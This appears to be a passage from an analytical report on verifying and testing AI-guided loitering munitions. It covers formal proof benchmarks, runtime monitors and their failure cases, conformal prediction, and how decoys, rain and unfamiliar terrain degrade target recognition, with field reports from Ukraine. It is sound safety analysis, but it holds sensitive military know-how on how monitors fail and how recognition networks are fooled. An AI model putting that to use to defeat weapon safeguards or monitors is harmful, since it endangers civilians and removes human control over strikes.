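The output cannot be negative in either half, so the property holds for the whole range. This splitting is called branching. Every ReLU whose input might be positive or negative may need a split, and each split can double the number of cases. With 300 such ReLUs there could be 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Linear bound propagation uses straight lines in x as bounds instead of fixed numbers. Between 0 and 2, ReLU(x) equals x, and ReLU(x − 1) never rises above the line x/2. The output is therefore at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative in this range, so no split is needed. ReLU(x − 1) also never falls below the line x − 1, so the output is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. These lines give the true range, 0 to 1. In a large network the lines fit less well and the bounds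 loosen from layer to layer, so the best tools calculate linear bounds, split where they are too loose, and repeat.

### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

Much of this work began with ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An experimental version used 45 small neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford introduced Reluplex, a program that could prove properties of these networks. One property was that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex avoided many splits by dividing a ReLU into its two cases only when it could make no progress otherwise. Even so, some proofs took days and others never finished.

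The ACAS Xu networks are now one of the benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual contest between tools for verifying neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within a time limit of about two minutes per check. The software company MathWorks offers its customers the same task as a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*.

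"Settled" does not mean "safe". A tool solves a check either by proving the property or by finding an input that breaks it, and it found such an input for 47 of the 186. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had these results on a selection of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Properties proved | Properties disproved | Share of checks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
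| Malware detection | 102,000 to 1.5 million | About 4,000 | 131 | 19 | 100% |
| Image recognition, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Image recognition, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| Image recognition, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| Image recognition, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 100% |

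The number of weights in a network poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every check on VGG-16, the largest network, but some of those checks allowed only a single pixel to change. It did worst on tiny transformers, a more recent design with more complicated arithmetic. The α,β-CROWN team itself supplied the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets and had removed the easiest checks, so the percentages for those sets apply to harder checks.

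The traffic-sign row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to put a neural network that interprets camera images in a weapon. In every check the tool solved, which was nearly all of them, it found a small change to the picture that made the network misread the sign.

Verification tools can be wrong. One benchmark consisted of 50 false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA reported 18. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 proofs, but counterexamples contradicted 19 of them when the organisers allowed for rounding errors of a millionth. One of NNV's methods for large networks gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce a proof for each property they report as verified.

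They also found that the same picture could break a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A proof for the munition's network should therefore allow for rounding on its flight computer, which may round differently from the workstation where the engineers trained the network.

Most VNN-COMP checks cover a single pass through a network, but in flight each score the network produces affects the next image it receives. Sasaki (2026) describes a companion competition in which tools verify a network together with the system it controls. This is closer to how a weapon operates, though engineers then need equations for how the system moves and what its sensors will detect next.

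### No formula for "civilian"

Engineers can write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges for two angles and a distance. They have no similar way to write "a picture of a civilian vehicle". What they can write is a condition about one particular picture, such as a photograph of a bus:

If no pixel differs from this photograph by more than one step of brightness, the radar score stays below 0.97.

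For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, this condition covers up to 3^50,176 pictures, a number with almost 24,000 digits. To a person, they would all look like the same photograph of a bus. The condition doesn't cover photographs of that bus from behind or at dusk, or photographs of any other bus.

The conditions checked can correspond to real movements, but they tend to be extremely narrow. In a VNN-COMP benchmark on indoor objects, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 checks on whether a network would still recognise an object if the camera moved. In the benchmark designers' example, the camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas the munition travels many metres between pictures.

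A partial way round this is to have a second neural network generate the images. In another benchmark, a generator turns five numbers into a camera image of a vehicle ahead. One number sets the distance and the other four vary the surroundings. Three tools solved all 21 checks on whether the distance that another network estimated from the image matched the distance given to the generator. Engineers could build a similar generator for buses and prove that the munition's network never classifies any bus it can produce as a radar. But the proof would not cover a bus with a ladder on its roof if the generator cannot produce one, and checking the generator against real buses raises the same problems as checking a simulator.

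To prove that the munition never selects a civilian vehicle, engineers would need a condition on pixels that every picture of a civilian vehicle meets and no picture of a radar meets. That condition would already distinguish the two, so they could use it in place of the network.

Even then, an image may not show who is a civilian, because "civilian" is a legal status that depends on what people are doing and on facts that no camera records. A bus can look the same whether it carries commuters or soldiers, and more computing power will not change this.

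Supporters of formal proof can reply that proving narrower properties still rules out whole classes of failure. Engineers could prove that a corrupted picture never crashes the munition's software, that the camera program cannot start a dive by itself, that a stop order remains in force after a restart, and that no dive begins with less than 20 seconds of the hour left. An ordinary programming mistake in these areas could kill people, and random trials might take years to find it. Proof would also let testers use more of their limited flights to test recognition, which they can check only through trials.

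This reply is convincing as long as nobody mistakes proof of the narrow properties for proof of the broad one. In the earlier invented example, up to 8.1% of dives break the rule for starting a dive in the real world because an entry in the munition's memory is wrong. Proving that the software obeys the rule would not prevent those dives, but an officer who hears that a weapon is "formally verified" may well assume that it would.

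Designers can also move important decisions out of the network and into code that is easier to prove correct. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can block a dive unless the receiver has matched a radar signal in the last ten seconds. Engineers can prove that this code works whatever score the camera network gives, whereas they have no hope of proving that the network gives a low score to every vehicle without a working radar. The munition would then never dive based on a camera image alone, though it could still hit a bus near a transmitting radar.

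## Checks that run while the weapon is operating

The few lines of code that block a dive without a recent radar signal keep working after launch, when testing and proof are over. They are a simple runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system as it operates and can restrict or stop it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that machines with learned parts need such monitors because no design, test or proof can guarantee that the machines will meet only situations their engineers anticipated.

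### A simple backup for a complicated controller

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an arrangement called Simplex. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody has proved anything about, normally flies the aircraft. A monitor repeatedly predicts whether the aircraft will soon cross a limit. If so, a switch transfers control to a backup controller, which flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have proved safe.

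The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The monitor switches at the edge of that region. The Boeing 777 uses a related scheme, in which a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that design.

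Engineers then need to prove properties of only the monitor, the switch and the backup, and can retrain the network without repeating the proofs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that doesn't require an advance proof of the backup. Its monitor instead checks each proposed plan during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16s avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

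### Where the backup has to take over

Suppose the munition must not leave its square and is flying straight at the edge at 50 m/s. The backup manoeuvre is a level U-turn with a radius of 200 m, and the munition takes 0.5 seconds to react (all these numbers are invented). It flies 25 m before it starts to turn. A quarter of the way round the circle it is flying parallel to the edge, 200 m further forward. The backup must therefore take over at least

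50 × 0.5 + 200 = 225 m

before the edge. The radius depends heavily on speed. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give it as v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 50 m/s, a bank of about 52 degrees produces a 200 m radius. At 100 m/s the same bank produces an 800 m radius, and the backup has to take over 850 m before the edge.

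The figure of 225 m leaves out wind. With a 10 m/s wind blowing towards the edge, the munition covers 30 m during the delay. It then keeps approaching the edge for about 7.1 seconds, during which the turn carries it 196 m forward and the wind another 71 m. It needs 297 m in total, so if the backup takes over at 225 m, the munition ends up 72 m outside the square. The engineers' proof would still be valid, because they assumed still air.

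The safe distance must also allow for navigation error. If the munition's position estimate can be wrong by 30 m, the safe distance grows to 327 m. Without that margin, the munition could fly 30 m outside the square even on a windless day, while its log showed that it never crossed the edge. A strip 327 m wide along all four sides keeps the munition out of about 13% of the square, although the camera can still look into the strip. A better monitor measures the wind and accounts for the munition's heading, so the munition can fly close to the edge when flying parallel to it.

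### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

American F-16s have carried a monitor of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path from its navigation data and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

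Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. If these were independent trials, they would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 560. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground-collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in service. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave the same totals when announcing that Israeli F-16s would get the system.

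A count of saves leaves out the crashes that Auto GCAS failed to prevent, so it is not a success rate. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes one such crash in South Korea on 6 May 2023. About 11 seconds after an F-16 took off into cloud, a partial loss of electrical power cut off its navigation data. The pilot's main horizon display kept moving but was wrong. Auto GCAS, which needed the same data, reported a fault and did not intervene. The disoriented pilot ejected at about 700 feet with minor injuries, and the aircraft crashed into a field.

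A single fault misled the pilot and disabled the monitor. The munition's monitor should therefore have its own power supply and its own way of estimating position, and the software should treat a monitor failure as a reason not to dive.

Shapiro lists three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that repeatedly took control would endanger pilots and disrupt their missions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that Auto GCAS acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up. A weapon's designers should probably put prevention ahead of non-interference, because failing to abort may kill people, while a needless abort wastes one munition. They still have to consider where an aborted munition will come down, since it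 could do harm there.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and the complicated controller it monitors is a human pilot. The X-62A, a modified F-16 at the Air Force's Test Pilot School, can also fly under the control of neural networks. The Air Current reports that the X-62A's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot.

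In September 2023 an AI-controlled X-62A flew a mock dogfight against a human pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* states that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. That does not show how often the automatic trips acted. An official quoted there said the trips let the team change a network after a flight and fly the new version within hours. Trips could give the munition's developers the same freedom to change its software, but the munition has no safety pilot to take over.

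Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler kind of monitor on the X-62A in September 2024. It mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller that flies a 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is how much room the aircraft would have left if it began the backup turn now, and β sets how sharply the monitor reacts. If h is in metres and β is 0.05, the backup has less than 1% of the control when h is 100 m, 37% at 20 m and full control at 0 m.

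The team ran 14 tests over five flights, in which a human pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed inside its permitted area and altitudes throughout, but it exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the team's model assumed. The model also left out wind. Even 14 perfect tests would rule out only failure rates above about 19%, so most of the confidence has to come from the mathematics, which depends on the model.

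The X-62A flights also provide little evidence about target recognition. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft does not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries.

### Why position is easier to monitor than identity

A munition's distance from a boundary changes gradually. A munition flying at 50 m/s in still air needs at least 20 seconds to reach a boundary 1,000 m away, so the monitor has plenty of warning. The monitor can predict the munition's path from a few equations and check satellite navigation against another instrument.

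A vehicle's score has no such limit on how fast it can change. A shadow may raise a crane's score from 0.40 to 0.98 between one picture and the next, and no equation predicts when this will happen. The munition also carries no second instrument that shows what a vehicle really is.

The backup also differs. When the munition nears the edge, it can make a simple U-turn and continue searching. Nobody has a simple, proven recogniser that could take over when the network's output is in doubt, so the monitor can only block the attack. That is usually safer, but a monitor that is too sensitive will block nearly every attack, including the ones the commander needs.

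### Checks on what the camera sees

The simplest check is a confidence threshold, such as the 0.97 in the munition's specification. It works when mistaken matches tend to score lower than correct ones, but they often don't for kinds of object absent from the network's training data. A network trained only on radar vehicles, lorries, buses and cars may have to divide its confidence among those four. It could then score a combine harvester as a radar at 0.98 because the harvester looks even less like the other three.

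Designers can add a check for whether a picture resembles the training pictures. One approach compares the numbers the picture produces in the network's later layers with those the training pictures produced. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes another, training an object detector on road scenes and artificial outliers. On pictures of unfamiliar objects, this detector made fewer false detections than an ordinary one and assigned lower confidence to those it did make.

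Xuefeng Du and colleagues introduced that method in 2022. When they set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar objects, it also accepted about 44% of the unfamiliar objects in a general collection of photographs, compared with about 81% for a plain confidence score. Later methods have lowered this error rate, but a crane that looks like a radar is likely to be harder to flag than a random household object. These detectors also miss mistakes about familiar objects, such as a lorry that the network misreads in poor light.

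A third check requires different sensors to agree. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that duplicate computers are vulnerable to the same design faults, so engineers prefer to combine different algorithms or kinds of sensor. The munition already combines a camera and a receiver, but this does not solve the problem of the crane parked beside a transmitting radar.

The receiver could help more if it also measured the signal's direction. If it were accurate to within 2 degrees, the uncertainty at a range of 1,500 m would be about 52 m to either side, too much to distinguish the radar from a crane 30 m from it. At 300 m the uncertainty would be about 10 m, small enough to distinguish them, but a munition travelling at 50 m/s would then be only six seconds from impact.

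### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a network's output without assuming that the network is accurate. It produces a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. For the munition, the labels might be "radar" and "other", and it would dive only if "radar" were the only label in the set.

Engineers keep labelled pictures of n vehicles out of training. For each picture, they calculate how badly the true label fits the network's output, for example as 1 minus the network's score for that label. They choose an error rate α and sort these misfit values from smallest to largest. The threshold is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. With 999 vehicles and an α of 5%, that is the 950th value. In flight, the set contains every label whose misfit is no higher than the threshold.

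As *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) sets out, the guarantee is then:

1 − α ≤ probability that the set contains the true label ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit holds if no two misfit values are equal. In the example, the probability lies between 95% and 95.1%. If the new vehicle comes from the same source as the other 999, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and 950 of those places fall within the threshold.

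An officer could easily misread this as a promise that 95% of the vehicles labelled "radar" are radars. In a square with 1,000 vehicles, the guarantee allows about 50 sets to leave out the true label. If all 50 were sets for lorries and buses and contained only the label "radar", the munition would have 50 false matches and at most five correct ones.

Engineers can get a more useful guarantee by using only vehicles that are not radars and setting α to 1 in 6,300, the limit that the commander's requirement implied. They need pictures of at least 6,299 different such vehicles. With exactly that many, the munition may rule out "other" only if that label fits the new vehicle worse than it fitted any of the 6,299. A poor network would then find very few radars, but on average it would not exceed the permitted rate of false matches.

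The method assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the stored vehicles and the new one would not change the probabilities. This assumption fails if the stored pictures come from summer and the munition flies in snow. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that changing the mix of diagnoses in a test set can break the guarantee. A square with many building sites could break it in the same way, because it would contain more cranes than the stored sample. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies the method to runways, which engineers can photograph in advance, but an army can't do the same for a disguise the enemy hasn't used yet.

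The guarantee is also an average, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it may not hold for each subgroup. If 2% of vehicles are ambulances, the sets could leave out the true label for every ambulance and still reach 95% overall by including it for 97% of the other vehicles.

### Ways of stopping

A munition in the air cannot stop and wait for help when its monitor raises an alarm, as a car can, so its designers need several ways to end the flight.

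A recall orders the munition to leave the area and land. It requires a working link, enough fuel and somewhere to land. An abort breaks off an attack that has already begun. Suppose a dive lasts eight seconds and the munition needs the last three to pull out. The video takes half a second to reach the crew, the stop order takes half a second to get back, and the software has up to one second to react. The crew then has three seconds to notice a bus and decide whether to abort. After that, the munition may still be able to steer towards an empty patch of ground or disarm its fuse, though even an inert munition can kill someone it hits.

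A time-out needs no message, so it is the most dependable way to end a flight when the enemy is jamming. Because it depends on a reliable clock, the specification uses two clocks.

Self-neutralisation makes the warhead harmless after the munition comes down. The CCW's amended protocol on mines sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and each mine must have a backup that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs down. With both mechanisms, at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If 10% fail to destroy themselves, the backup must deactivate 99% of those mines to meet that limit. If cold weather stops both mechanisms, multiplying their separate failure rates will make the mines look much safer than they are.

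### When the crew loses contact

Under the specification, the munition may continue for two minutes without contact and must then abort. Suppose jamming cuts off contact with 100 flights early on. If they all continue, they hit 60 radars and 5 other vehicles at the invented odds used earlier, whereas they hit nothing if they all abort. Suppose also that the crew would have sent a stop order on two of these flights, perhaps because friendly troops had captured a radar. If all 100 continue, about one of the 65 hits, on average, is an attack the crew would have tried to stop.

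On those numbers, many commanders would let the munition continue. But losing contact and needing to stop an attack often have the same cause. During a rapid advance, both sides jam more heavily and friendly troops are more likely to be among the targets. If the crew would have wanted to stop 20 of the 100 flights, about 13 of the hits would come from those flights.

Aborting can also lead to deaths. If aircraft are due to cross the square at 12:30, a radar that survives may help the enemy shoot them down.

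A person chooses the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 barred such weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The same rule would defeat the purpose of an autonomous munition, which its users may want because they expect to lose contact.

A compromise is to narrow the munition's permission to attack as its information ages. While in contact, it could attack anywhere in the square. After two minutes without contact, it could attack only in areas the commander had marked beforehand as empty of civilians and out of reach of friendly troops. After ten minutes, it would disarm and land. The commander would have to choose those areas and times for each launch, depending on how fast the front is moving.

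If friendly troops broadcast their positions, a monitor could use more recent information about where they are, but this also requires a link. The Air Force has had a similar problem with a version of Auto GCAS that also prevents mid-air collisions. According to AFRL, the software was ready, but no data link had enough speed and encryption for operations.

If the munition aborts while the enemy is jamming it, the crew may not receive its report, so the pilots due at 12:30 have to assume that the radars are still working.

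## How combat conditions weaken the evidence

Makers of cars and airliners use many of the same methods, but an army at war, unlike them, has to expect an enemy to change the surroundings to make its software fail. It may also have few pictures of its targets, and it often can't find out afterwards what its weapon hit. In war, the data a system receives can suddenly become very different from the data engineers trained or tested it on, sometimes because the enemy intended it. Engineers call this difference distribution shift.

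### The same software with more false alarms

In its tests, the munition's camera network detected 95% of radar vehicles and raised a false alarm on 1% of other vehicles, so about a third of its nominations in the square were correct. Now suppose the enemy disguises 30 of the 995 other vehicles as radars, and the network accepts 24 of them (these numbers are invented too). It is also raining, and drops on the lens raise the false-alarm rate for the remaining 965 vehicles from 1% to 2.7%, which adds 26 false alarms. The overall rate is now 50 in 995, or 5%, and the proportion of correct nominations is

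4.75 / (4.75 + 50) ≈ 9%.

The software is unchanged and the test report is still accurate for the conditions it describes, but the munition is now flying in different conditions.

Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a demonstration in western Ukraine in which a light shower blurred a self-guided drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes.

A dive at a decoy wastes a munition, but the 26 vehicles misread in the rain may include buses and ambulances. If each munition dives at the first vehicle it nominates, and the army keeps launching until it destroys a radar, the army will need about 11 or 12 munitions instead of three. It will also hit five or six undisguised vehicles instead of two.

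### Recognition on unfamiliar ground

An army may have only a few pictures of an enemy's newest radar, perhaps from a parade or from a captured example on its own test range, whereas a car company can film millions of ordinary streets. The army will probably keep its pictures secret, so outside researchers work with public substitutes. For more than 25 years, the main set of radar images they have used is MSTAR, an American collection that shows ten types of military vehicle. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud.

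Neural networks score about 99% on MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles. For *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle in every training and test image, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle evidently differs in some way that a network can learn. Researchers had noticed this problem by 2005.

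Shaya then used a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in several settings. A network trained on images from sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8% on other images from those places, but 22.8% on images from a factory, a town and woodland. Blanking out the background in training and testing raised the lower score to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the drop, but not most of it. SARATR-X, a model already trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored only 16.8%.

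These percentages don't carry over to the munition, because telling 40 types apart is harder than telling a radar vehicle from everything else, and Shaya tried only a few training methods. Testers who withhold a random tenth of the pictures from the developers will get a figure like the 96.8%, because the withheld pictures come from the same places as the rest. Testers need to withhold whole places, and preferably whole seasons and sensors as well. According to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a good recogniser also has to cope with radars that use other frequencies or produce coarser images.

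Shaya found similar losses when the radar looked down at the vehicles from a new angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Adding training angles did not help if the total number of pictures stayed the same.

Uneven coverage of viewing angles in the training pictures can also mislead a network. In one experiment, the network had seen 30 of the 40 types from the test angle, but had seen the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It recognised those ten 9% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had seen no types from the test angle. It mislabelled 89.5% of their pictures as one of the 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate the test angle with those 30. If the munition's developers had aerial pictures of radars but mostly ground-level pictures of ambulances,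 their network might likewise treat a view from above as a sign of a radar.

The radar's angle is always known, so Shaya suggests passing a picture to an analyst when its angle is too far from any in the training data. The munition has no analyst, but it could circle until it sees the vehicle from a familiar angle, or hold off attacking. Commanders can apply the same idea to whole missions by keeping a weapon within its approved operating conditions, meaning the targets, places, times, weather and enemy measures for which testers have cleared it.

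Large amounts of data do not always help. Ukraine has collected an enormous amount of drone video since 2022, but Kate Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told the Kyiv Independent that most of it came from cheap analogue cameras. Bondar said that software trained on this video can tell a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian.

### Enemies who choose the conditions

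A run of 2,995 trials without a failure rules out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 only if combat conditions are like those in the trials and occur about as often. An enemy looks for a condition in which the weapon fails and then repeats it. If the testers never thought of a disguise that fools the network every time, the enemy can put it on every lorry it owns.

Both armies in Ukraine use decoys. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage that confuse both recognition software and human operators. 112.ua's *Russians on the front line set up mannequins*, citing The Telegraph, reports that Russian troops use realistic dummies, some with weapons, to draw drone attacks.

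Decoys fool people as well as machines. According to CSIS, AI software can spot some decoys that deceive the human eye, provided that developers keep supplying it with fresh data. But a pilot who hears about a new decoy can start watching for it within hours, while a network with fixed weights will keep making the same mistake until someone retrains it.

Requiring a radar signal as well as a camera match helps against silent decoys. If the receiver still confirms 80% of the real radars and 5% of the false alarms, the averages become 3.8 correct nominations and 2.5 wrong ones, so about 60% are correct. If the 24 successful decoys also transmit convincingly, only about 13% are correct, because the same decoys now fool both sensors, which were supposed to fail for different reasons.

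Testers can partly make up for this by giving the weapon to a separate team that tries to fool the network, then reporting how often the weapon fails against the team's best trick. That failure rate is a better guide than an average over ordinary traffic, though it still depends on the team being as inventive as the enemy.

### Updates that outrun the tests

Developers in Ukraine can quickly update their software in response to a new decoy. The team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type, according to CSIS. It then updates its listening stations remotely.

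A false alarm from a microphone does much less harm than one from a munition. If the munition's developers also retrained its network every week, and testers could run 100 trials a day, they would finish 700 trials of each version on the day the next one replaced it. Even with no failures, those trials would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 230.

If the army keeps the old version of the network, it relies on tests against last month's decoys, and those tests go out of date as the enemy changes its disguises. Keeping the old version is therefore not necessarily safer than switching to a new one that the army has hardly tested.

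A cheap first check is to run both versions on the same stored pictures and examine every disagreement. Say the new version corrects 60 mistakes about cranes and makes 15 new ones about ambulances. The total number of mistakes falls by 45, but a reviewer might well reject the update, which the totals alone would not have prompted. Testers can then spend their live flights on ambulances. This comparison will miss any change that the stored pictures don't bring out, so the army could also give the new version to a few crews first. (Whether it needs a fresh legal review is a separate question.)

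### Groups of weapons

Most trials test a single munition. If six fly over the same area and each has a 5% chance of hitting the wrong thing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. This calculation assumes that they fail independently, which is doubtful when all six use the same neural network and their sensors pick up the same objects.

The munitions may also affect each other. To save time, designers might let a match by one munition lower the score that the others need. A single false match could then lead several munitions to attack a crane that none of them would have attacked alone. Smoke from the first strike might hide the remaining radars and leave the other five munitions choosing among worse matches. Testers cannot try every case, because if one munition can be in ten different situations, six can be in a million combinations.

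Neither side can test in advance how its machines and the enemy's will react to each other, because neither has the other's software. If the radars switch off automatically whenever they detect a munition overhead, the munition, which needs a recent signal before it dives, may circle for an hour without attacking. That result is harmless, but others may not be. Charles Ovink, the United Nations official who doubted the available test methods, also warned the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that military AI could shorten the time for decisions and lead to unintended escalation.

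There are few measurements of how swarms behave in combat. According to CSIS, swarming in Ukraine was still limited to small experiments at the end of 2024. *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that by September 2025 Ukrainian forces had flown over a hundred missions with Swarmer, software that lets a group of drones decide which strikes first and adapt if one fails. The number of missions does not measure how often a group did something that its members would not have done separately.

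Designers can avoid much of the problem by giving each munition its own part of the square and no link to the others. Results from single-unit trials then apply more directly, but the army loses the advantages of munitions that work as a group.

### Strikes that nobody can check

On a test range, testers know what the munition hit because they parked the vehicles themselves. This knowledge, which engineers call ground truth, may be missing after a real strike.

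In an extreme case reported in June 2026, a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in an autonomous mode, with no video and no connection to an operator. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that piloted drones later searched the area and their crews concluded that the autonomous drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. Even if the account is right, it is hard to calculate an error rate from it, because the crews saw only what was left, which may not have been everything the drones attacked.

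Gaps like this can make a field error rate almost meaningless. Suppose observers identify what the munition hit in 40 of 100 strikes, and find 36 radars and four other vehicles. The error rate looks like 10%, but the true number of wrong strikes could be from 4 to 64. The 40 identified strikes are also unlikely to be typical, because a wreck in an open field is easier to identify than one in a wood or a village.

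A military could get better evidence by picking strikes at random and making a serious effort to identify what each one hit. If it checked 59 strikes and found no mistakes, it could rule out an error rate above 5%, just as in a trial. But it would have to send a drone or an informant to all 59 sites, including the dangerous ones, because skipping those would bias the sample.

Sometimes the side under attack knows more than the attacker. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials and drone experts said that people had programmed it to fly to the station, where it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Their evidence, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), is that the drones had cameras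 and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. This evidence comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage reporters saw was from other drones.

If the drone had no antenna, it could not send data back to the people who launched it. The Ukrainians had the bodies and the debris, but the deaths do not establish that the network misidentified anything. People had sent the drone to a petrol station, and the network may have recognised the tanks correctly and then steered badly.

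Kramer reports that Ukrainian officials could read which kinds of target the drone had learned to attack because the computer's memory was not encrypted. This information would be as useful to a defender deciding what to disguise as it was to the investigators. An army that loses a munition over enemy territory may have to assume that the enemy can now practise against the munition's network.

### What the reports from Ukraine measure

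Most AI on drones in Ukraine performs a narrower task than the AI in the invented munition. With terminal guidance, a pilot picks a target on a screen and software steers the drone for the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range ones. Ukraine's defence ministry has described a capability closer to autonomy, saying that some long-range drones can identify targets in the final phase of flight (Euromaidan Press, 2026, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*).

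Reported success rates are high. CSIS, drawing on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of attacks that succeed from 10–20% to 70–80%. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed a rise from 20% to 80%. A Russian Telegram channel credits the Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against supply lorries, with a success rate of more than 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. A Russian source has little reason to exaggerate the Hornet's success, but it may not know about the drones that never arrived.

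The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. A Ukrainian officer quoted in 112.ua's *Half of Ukrainian drones do not reach their target* gave 30–35% as a normal success rate. A rise from that rate to 80% multiplies it by about two and a half, not by four or more. A serviceman in a Hornet unit told NV (2026) that better tactics, more experienced crews and closer work with intelligence had also contributed.

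Soldiers have also described many failures. In 2025 they told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting had trouble with moving vehicles and among trees, and sometimes mistook shiny puddles for vehicles. Interest in the technology had collapsed in mid-2024, after a company sold cheap kits without training and many of them worked badly. The technology has improved since then, so both these complaints and the older success rates are a poor guide to the drones of late 2026.

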